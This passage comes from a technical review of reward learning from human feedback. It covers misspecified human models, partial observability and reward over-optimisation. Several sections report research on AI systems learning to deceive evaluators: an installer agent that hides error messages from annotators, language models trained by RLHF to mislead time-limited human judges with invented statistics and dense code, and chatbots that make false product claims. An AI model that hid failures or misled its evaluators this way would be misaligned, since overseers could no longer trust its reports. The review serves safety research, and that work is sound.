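With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this limit is 400. For comparison, D is 1.39 if a person always takes the same action and the model expects all four to be equally likely. The formula shows that D shrinks to zero as the error in the discount factor does, but it doesn't guarantee that D is small when people plan far ahead.

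### Tests with simulated and human behaviour

Hong and colleagues therefore also measured the errors in experiments. In three gridworlds, the agent could reach a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer waypoint with a lower reward, and 30% of its moves went astray. The learner had to infer the reward for the goal from simulated demonstrators, which it assumed were noisily rational. The demonstrators instead either underestimated how often moves went astray or discounted the future too steeply. Small differences between the learner's model and the demonstrators' behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

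The result was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the lander sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

The researchers then collected games from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human behaviour. The learner's model of the human began as a nearly optimal player, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily as the model approached the human behaviour.

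These tests suggest that ordinary biases are less harmful than the adversarial one in the first theorem, but the tests were fairly easy. Each reward had only one unknown parameter, and in the human test, the learner's model moved directly towards the right answer. Researchers who improve a model of people don't know the right answer, and may correct one bias while missing another.

### Why other proofs are more pessimistic

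*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in a learner's model of human choice are harmless. If the learner assumes that people choose perfectly, no error is harmless. If it assumes noisy rationality, it still finds the best policies as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. But it is sure to rank all policies correctly only if the model's sole error is in β.

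For example, suppose actions A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person takes them 40%, 25% and 35% of the time, perhaps because C is a habit. A learner that assumes noisy rationality correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B, so it would choose C over B if A were unavailable later.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* allowed for small errors by using the same 0-to-1 measure of ranking differences as the proofs about new environments. It proved that under noisy rationality, or any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce a ranking error of almost 1.

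This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' second theorem because the two results measure error differently. Suppose A is better than B by 0.01. With β = 1, a noisily rational person picks A 50.25% of the time. If a slight habit reduces this to 49.75%, the learner concludes that B is better by 0.01. This error is small by Hong and colleagues' measure, since the estimated gap has moved by only 0.02, but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, since the ranking has reversed.

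Which measure is more useful depends on why the choices were nearly even. If A and B are almost equally good, the reversal loses almost nothing. But a gap of 10 points and a β of 0.001 would also give 50.25%, and then the reversal loses 10 points.

The results also differ in which reward functions they allow. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the assumed discount factor or effects of actions, however small, can lead to a ranking error of about 0.5, meaning the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The proofs rely on potential shaping and shifts between successor states. Hong and colleagues exclude this ambiguity by assuming that only one set of parameters fits the data best. That is plausible for a reward with one or two well-chosen parameters, but less so for a neural network that can represent many reward functions. Skalse and Abate also criticise strong log-concavity as an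 opaque condition and point out that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often it holds.

Errors in the discount factor can also be harmless or mild. In the earlier robot example, a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.83 takes the direct route to the goal, worth 5, because the detour is worth only 0.83 × 6 = 4.98. A learner that assumes 0.84 infers that the direct route is best at that discount factor, although the detour would be worth 5.04, which is 0.04 more. If the learner assumes 0.9, the detour would be worth 5.4, which is 0.4 more than the direct route.

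### The short-sighted walker

Large errors in the model of people are more worrying, and assuming that people are noisily rational can be one. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing the equation that a planner uses to value its options. These included random mistakes, optimism, loss aversion, overestimating one's control over chance, and several forms of short-sightedness. When the learner knew which kind of irrationality was present, it could learn more about the reward from seven of the eight, each at its most informative setting, than from perfectly rational behavior.

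One of their environments is a small icy grid with a hole and two rewards. A far-sighted walker detours around the hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward is 1 or 0. A walker who plans only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward if it is 1 but not if it is 0. We can therefore learn more about the rewards from the short-sighted walker's route, as we could from the short-sighted driver's.

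The same route misleads a learner that mistakes the short-sighted walker for a noisily rational one. Suppose the nearer reward is 1, the farther one is 4, and the walker plans too few steps ahead to consider the farther one. Ignoring discounting and the risk of falling, a noisily rational walker with β = 1 would choose the nearer reward only σ(−3) ≈ 5% of the time, or 95% of the time if the rewards were swapped. Each walk to the nearer reward shifts the learner's odds towards the wrong answer by a factor of 20, and two walks shift them by a factor of 400. A learner that knew how far ahead the walker planned would conclude only that the nearer reward is worth having, and would remain unsure about the farther one.

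Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality could be worse than learning nothing. They scored each learner by −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. With 64 equally likely reward functions, a learner that ignores the behaviour scores ln 64 = 4.2. A learner that becomes confident in a wrong function and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. Across the small random environments and the driving task, learners that modelled the irrationality correctly did better with some kinds than with others, but these differences were much smaller than the damage from using the wrong model.

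The learner's model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that correctly modeled the walker as short-sighted but confused planning a fixed number of steps ahead with discounting the future steeply. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to make their demonstrations more informative by acting short-sightedly. They tested only simulated people, so it isn't clear how well this would work when someone has several biases at once.

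### Being wrong about the options

A learner can also understand how someone chooses but be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely possibilities: the shopper would value the cheaper packet 2 more than the flashy one, or 2 less. If it assumes the shopper saw both packets, then with β = 1 it will conclude that the second possibility is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the first. If it knew the shopper had seen only the flashy packet, it would still consider the two possibilities equally likely after the purchase.

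This problem affects ordinary comparisons less because the learner knows which two options the annotator was shown. However, the annotator may not have examined both, or may not have seen everything the system did.

Freedman and colleagues tested the effect with demonstrations in four gridworlds containing lava, where reaching the goal earned 2 points. The table shows how much less return the robot earned, on average, than a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

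| Options the learner assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows are opposites because swapping the person's options with the ones the learner assumes reverses the effect. Freedman and colleagues proved that these errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse.

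The last row includes the worst failures. In one example, the person could choose between only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner's model of the person's options left out the other route and wrongly included several shorter routes with less lava. The chosen route was the worst of these options, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava.

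Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should assume too many options rather than too few. Including everything the person might have considered makes the chosen option less likely to look like the worst one. The evidence is limited because each row averages only 24 cases. The gain of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, and a few extreme cases account for much of the 2.06. The largest loss was 24.7.

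Assuming that a person considered more options than they did can also do harm, as it did with the peanuts. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so gave a long demonstration that crossed some lava. The learner wrongly assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one extra option lowered the robot's score by 0.67 points.

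If a robot's model leaves out some of a person's options, the person may do something the model rules out. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default policy, since its model is clearly wrong. If the model includes options the person doesn't have, their choice won't reveal the error in this way, so the researchers also propose that robots check with people when a choice seems unrealistic given the assumed options.

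## Judging behaviour that is only partly visible

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's judgements of its behaviour. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The annotators knew what they wanted and honestly reported what they saw, but they could not judge depth from the picture. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

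Collecting more labels from the same camera would not have helped, because every annotator would have had the same view. Training also makes such illusions more common, since it reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose a real grasp has a reward of 1 and anything else has a reward of 0. The robot succeeds in half of its attempts to grasp the object, and its failures are obvious. It can always hold its hand in front of the object instead, which looks the same as a real grasp. If annotators who see this view are 90% sure that the robot has grasped the object, genuine attempts receive an average reward of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while the fake receives 0.9 every time.

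### Training on what people believe happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a general model. The annotator sees observations o, such as a video or a log file, instead of the complete course of behaviour s. From these the annotator forms a belief B(s|o), which gives a probability to each course of behaviour that might have produced them. The believed return is the average of the true return G(s) under this belief:

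believed return of o = Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

Annotators then choose between two sets of observations with noisy rationality, but they compare believed returns:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β [believed return of o − believed return of o′])

The usual learner assumes that annotators saw everything, so it treats the return they believed a behaviour had as its actual return. If the same behaviour always produces the same observations, a learner with unlimited comparisons will recover the believed return exactly, apart from an added constant. Training then optimises the policy for believed return. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even without a separate reward model.

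The model assumes that annotators do not know which policy they are judging. If they knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, they would know that the hand was always empty, and the believed return would be right on average, but real annotators can't do this when the policy is a neural network.

Annotators can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which a learned policy can be worse than the truly best one:

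- *Deceptive inflation* means that the learned policy has a larger overestimation error and a higher believed return.
- *Overjustification* means that the learned policy has a smaller underestimation error and a lower true return.

The fake grasp is an example of deceptive inflation, which does not require the robot to intend to deceive anyone. The researchers illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work leaves the adviser better informed about it, but wastes time they could have used to discuss what to do next.

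Lang and colleagues proved that when this kind of training goes wrong, at least one of the two must occur. More precisely, suppose the learned policy has the highest possible believed return but not the highest true return, and the truly best policy does not have the highest believed return. For any policy, the averages satisfy

believed return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

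The learned policy has a higher believed return than the best policy but a lower true return. The learned policy must therefore have a larger overestimation error than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller underestimation error, which is overjustification. The theorem doesn't determine how much true return is lost, which depends on the task and on what annotators believe.

### When hiding an error pays

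Their main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is the extra penalty for hiding it.

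Annotators see only the log. If it doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Let q be the annotators' suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure. The believed return of the silent log is then 1 − q(5 + r), while a visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore pays if

1 − q(5 + r) > −4, or q < 5/(5 + r)

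When r = 5, the threshold is 50%. The table compares the agent's three options for two levels of suspicion and two chances of a successful installation.

| Chance of success | What the agent does after the drivers | True return | Believed return, 20% suspicion | Believed return, 80% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 50% | Tries openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries and hides errors | 1 | 5 | 2 |
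| 10% | Stops | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 10% | Tries openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries and hides errors | −7 | 0.2 | −5.2 |

With a 50% chance of success, the agent should try openly. If the evaluator's suspicion is 20%, training teaches the agent to hide errors instead, because a hidden failure appears to have a return of −1 when its actual return is −9. At 80% suspicion, the evaluator believes that trying openly has the highest return, so training finds the best policy.

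High suspicion among annotators does not help when the chance of success is only 10%. The agent should then stop, but stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, so suspicious annotators value it at −7. The agent therefore learns to make an open attempt that will probably fail, because annotators can see that it has hidden nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return by 3.5 points. No level of suspicion would teach the agent to stop. An attempt with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a better one if it succeeds, so annotators always rate it higher on average.

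Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by fitting reward models to the choices of a simulated annotator. With a 50% success rate, the policy switched from hiding errors to trying openly at exactly the point the formula predicted.

Annotators who trust an agent too much can also teach it to do nothing. In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which people dislike reading. Suppose a success is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, detailed logging lowers the value of a success by 1, and the chance of success is 50%. A quiet installation is best, with an average value of 2. But if annotators who see no message are 90% sure that the installation succeeded, they value skipping it at 4.5, and the agent learns to skip it. If they are only 10% sure, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging, which has an average value of 1.5.

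### Modelling what annotators believe

A learner that knew the annotators' beliefs could avoid some of these mistakes by looking for returns that, when weighted by those beliefs, explain the annotators' choices. Suppose it has learned the value of stopping from the other logs, and annotators treat the silent log as worth 4.5 more than stopping. If the learner knows they were 90% sure that the installation had succeeded, it can work out that success is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5. In this example, the feedback determines all the returns, apart from an added constant.

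The CUDA example is harder because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. If annotators who see that log think each is equally likely, their feedback determines only the average value of the two. The true values are 10 and 10, but 0 for an open success and 20 for a success with errors hidden would fit equally well. A system that learned the second pair would hide errors even though it had a perfect model of the annotators' beliefs. In general, the feedback can't rule out a change G′ to the returns if some reward function could produce it and

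Σ B(s|o) × G′(s) = 0 for every possible o

Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best in the environment where people gave the feedback.

Lang and colleagues used four versions of the two examples to compare the usual learner with one that knew the annotator's beliefs. The usual learner never found the best policy. The learner that knew the beliefs found it in three cases and hid errors in the fourth. Ambiguity remained in the fourth case and in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also found a case where some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the annotator's limited view.

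Nobody knows another person's beliefs exactly, so it matters how much an error in the belief model distorts the result. Lang and colleagues proved that, if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns, though the constant of proportionality can be large. For example, if a successful silent installation is worth 5 and annotators are 90% sure that it succeeded, a learner that assumes 85% infers a value of 4.5/0.85 ≈ 5.3. If they are only 10% sure and the learner assumes 5%, it infers 0.5/0.05 = 10, twice the true value. The error is larger in the second case because feedback on a silent log gives little information about the value of success when annotators think success is very unlikely.

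Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it more realistic to assume that people judge how strongly certain features are present, such as whether the robot has grasped the ball, since people don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. Their learner attributes feedback to the features that the annotator believed were present. If annotators praise a robot hand that only appears to grasp the ball because of its position in front of the camera, the learner infers that they value grasping and doesn't reward the position.

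Suppose annotators give 5 points to a clip they believe shows a smooth movement and a grasp, and 2 points to one they believe shows only a smooth movement. A grasp must then be worth 3 points, so if the grasp in the first clip was faked, that clip's true value is 2. But if annotators believed that every smooth movement ended in a grasp, their scores would determine only the sum of the two values. Lang and Forré proved that this ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of what annotators believed about the examples they saw.

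This still requires a list of the features people care about and a record of what they believed. To relax this requirement, the researchers prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it represents everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models but have not tested the idea. Lang and colleagues mention the simpler option of combining many cheap judgements based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full views.

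### Experiments with human judges

People can have all the evidence and still see only part of it because they have too little time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training leads models to exploit this. In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer. Participants had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

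The researchers trained two models to answer reading questions, one using a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other using a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Participants then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after this training, without knowing which model had written each answer.

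| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Participants' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isn't affected by differences in accuracy. Participants did not put in less effort after training either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs.

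Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant. Afterwards they were more coherent, and one used invented statistics that convinced a participant. The trained programming model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, which was harder to follow. Participants had to rely more on their own tests, and some of the model's wrong programs passed all of those tests.

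Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training on the reading task was unrealistic. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not assess whether an argument was true. The software also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model being trained could therefore do little except guess and sound convincing.

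Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the learned reward rose. Part of the original result may therefore have depended on the older model.

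The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real annotators often can't check a long source. That concern is realistic, but it doesn't explain why the model giving the answers also couldn't see most of the passage. Their participants did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the new study did not repeat that part of the experiment. The reading results are still weak evidence that ordinary training would produce such misleading models, since a model with enough information could earn reward by being right.

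The programming results are less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment without them. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far standard training leads models to act on it.

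### Judging after the consequences are known

Sometimes the annotator can't see what matters because it hasn't happened yet. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation has to guess whether the product will be any good, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating after the person has seen the consequences. So that people don't have to live with bad advice, a language model simulates what would happen after the person's decision, and the annotator sees this outcome before giving feedback.

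The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. If it uses the product's real specifications and ignores what the chatbot said, an exaggerated claim can't improve the simulated outcome. The claim could still affect which product the person buys, but a bad purchase would then count partly against the chatbot.

In the main test, a chatbot advised customers choosing between three products without being able to see all the products' features. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 was worth 0.8. A language model played the customers during training and supplied the feedback.

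When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but the true value of their decisions fell below zero. One of these chatbots told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products had that resolution, when none did. The version trained with hindsight gave the correct answer. Its customers made better decisions, and their satisfaction also rose.

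Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 when they made their decision, and again after those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
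|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, that rating was not significantly correlated with the value of the decision, so collecting more of these ratings would not have revealed the problem.

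The shopping task suits this method unusually well because a single fact determines whether a purchase was good. Advice about a career or a medical treatment may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulation could miss the consequences that matter. People who didn't buy anything also got no new information before their second rating, so a chatbot could have talked them out of a good purchase and kept their approval.

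Hindsight would help in the software example if the annotator tried to run a program that needs CUDA. A hidden failure would then be obvious, and its believed return would drop from −1 to −9. But a successful installation would run equally well whether or not the agent had been hiding errors, so the annotator still couldn't tell whether it had.

### Help from AI critics

Annotators could also have an AI critic read the parts of the record that they can't see or have no time to check. Suppose the critic reads the agent's commands and reports a hidden failure with probability c, never raises a false alarm, and annotators believe it. When it reports nothing, annotators remain as suspicious as before. With r = 5, hiding a failure then pays only if

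(1 − c)(1 − q) > 0.5

A critic removes the incentive to hide failures if it catches more than 37.5% of hidden failures when suspicion is 20%, or more than half when there is no suspicion.

A critic has an advantage over general suspicion because it lowers the scores of agents that hid something without penalising those that stopped honestly. When the installation has a 10% chance of success, no level of suspicion can teach the agent to stop. But if annotators have no suspicion and the critic catches half of the hidden failures, stopping has a believed return of 1, compared with −2.5 for either kind of attempt. False alarms would weaken this advantage. If the critic wrongly flagged 40% of the agents that stopped, the believed return of stopping would fall to −3, and training would again favour a pointless attempt.

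There is some evidence that such help improves real labels. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, labels improved a reward model far more when annotators had AI assistants. Those annotators also had search engines and had to check facts and run code, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the assistants.

Wen and colleagues list several other forms of AI help, including written critiques, debates between models, generated test cases and breaking a task into smaller parts. They point out that most studies of these methods did not test them on subtle, misleading errors. Such tests matter because a policy trained on the judgements of assisted annotators will earn more reward for errors that both the annotators and the assistant miss.

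A method that finds planted errors may not work on errors that arise in training. Earlier researchers had used a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe distinguished bad programs from good ones almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a probe on programs from their own trained model, it did little better than guessing.

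## Reward models that pass their tests and produce bad behaviour

Engineers usually test a reward model on labelled comparisons they kept out of its training. A model can predict 97% of these labels correctly and still reward bad behaviour, because the test comparisons show the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. Optimising a policy moves it towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that was so rare in the data that nobody has checked its score.

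### How a small average error can ruin a policy

Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer to medical questions. A correct answer has a true reward of 1, a vague answer 0.5, and an answer with invented references 0. In the data, 49.9% of answers are correct, 50% are vague and 0.1% have invented references. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the third kind a 2, because those answers look thorough. Its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include an answer with invented references, so the reward model looks almost perfect on held-out comparisons.

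A policy that maximises this learned reward invents references every time. Its regret, the gap between its true return and the best possible return, is 1, the maximum here. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delays the problem. The table uses the earlier formula for the best policy at optimisation strength η, with a starting model that gives the three kinds of answer as often as they appear in the data.

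| η | Answers with invented references | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 22% | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Invented references outnumber correct answers once η exceeds ln 499, about 6.2. If invented references had been a thousand times rarer at the start, the threshold would have been 13.1, only about twice as high.

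A low average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible behaviour. Suppose each behaviour makes up at least a share d of the data, and the average error is ε. The policy can go wrong only if the reward model underrates the best behaviour or overrates the one the policy picks. Those two errors add up to at most ε/d, so the regret can't exceed ε/d. In the example d is 0.001, so guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. A real chatbot has so many possible answers that d is practically zero, which makes the guarantee useless. The bound describes the worst case, though, and a particular reward model may not contain an error that large.

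Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds, provided the data have enough coverage. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites their proof.

### Robots that learned the wrong reward

The main controlled study of this failure is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). They call the failure reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts held-out labels well but produces bad behaviour when optimised. In their three main simulated tasks, a robot had to move the tip of a jointed arm to a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A program used the true reward to label comparisons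 between recordings, so human error played no part. The recordings came from a skilled policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in.

The researchers fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons and trained policies on them. They also trained policies on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test labels | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
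|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The training algorithm did not cause the bad behaviour. In all three tasks, the policies trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful policies did. In the feeding task they averaged 277, compared with 124 for the policies that nearly always fed the patient.

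The feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The spoon's position can be measured in centimetres along a line through the mouth, with the mouth at 0 and negative numbers in front of the face. The true reward is highest at 0 and falls with distance in either direction. In most of the recordings the spoon approached from the front, so moving from −20 to −10 brought it both closer to the mouth and further back. The reward model learned to reward being further back. As a result, it gives a higher reward at +20 than at the mouth, even though the spoon is as far from the mouth at +20 as it was at −20.

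The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly learned that a folded arm was worse than a successful reach. But in the recordings, reward was slightly higher when the joints moved faster. The robot spun faster than the recorded arms had, so this slight correlation produced a large score.

The researchers made all 52,326 comparisons by pairing up 324 recordings, so the reward models saw less behaviour than the number of comparisons suggests. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in the feeding task, but only from 0% to 1% in the scratching task. In the reaching task, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, while the policy's average true return fell from −13 to −43.

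Tien and colleagues picked these tasks because they show the problem, so the results don't indicate how common it is. In another task, which required a simulated robot to run, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons or more. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### What made the learned rewards worse

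Tien and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time. They first removed distractors, which are inputs that do not affect the true reward. In the reaching task, these included the angles and speeds of the joints. The robot performed far better without them, and its performance fell almost linearly as the number of distractors rose. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses.

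Next they compared an error-free annotator with four flawed ones:

- one who was noisily rational, with β = 1
- one who gave more weight to later moments than to earlier ones
- one who skipped any pair in which both recordings were poor
- one who gave the wrong label 10% of the time at random

Noisy labels led to much worse policies, even though the reward model's accuracy on test labels stayed high. With the noisily rational annotator and the one who skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. The noisily rational annotator got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. Skipping pairs adds no wrong labels, but it leaves the reward model with no comparisons between two bad behaviours. With unlimited data, random flips don't change which option has the higher reward, but this doesn't help the reward model judge behaviour that is missing from the data.

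The researchers also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards in the feeding task. On the recordings, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the reward learned from perfect labels (0.165). On behaviour from the trained policies, the noisy-label reward was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A larger reward network also fitted the recordings better and the policies' behaviour worse. An engineer who chose between reward models by held-out accuracy could therefore pick the more harmful one.

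Hiding information from the reward model did the most damage. In one version of the feeding task, the labels still depended on what happened to the food, but the reward model received no information about it. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth and spilled the food, succeeding 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. A policy with the same limited inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information mattered mainly for learning the reward. The 97% success rate with all the inputs is well above the 60% in the main test, which suggests that results on this task vary considerably with the set-up.

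Reward models sometimes failed even when they had all the relevant inputs. Scratching involves touching the right spot, moving along the skin and not pressing too hard. The reward model could have learned this from positions and forces, but it did not, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

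### The over-optimisation curve

In the chatbot table, the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this over-optimisation in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised against those.

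They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true reward followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it falls to 1.16. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

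The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Random error alone would only slow its rise. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high scores then partly selects for positive noise, so each extra point of learned reward brings, on average, only half a point of true reward. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of an error that gets worse. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and training then produces answers far beyond the length at which adding more stops helping.

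Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, with a higher peak and a less severe fall. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once. Larger policies over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones.

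Skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

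### How far the data can support optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the labels reveal nothing about any others. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, so the gain can't be much larger than that.

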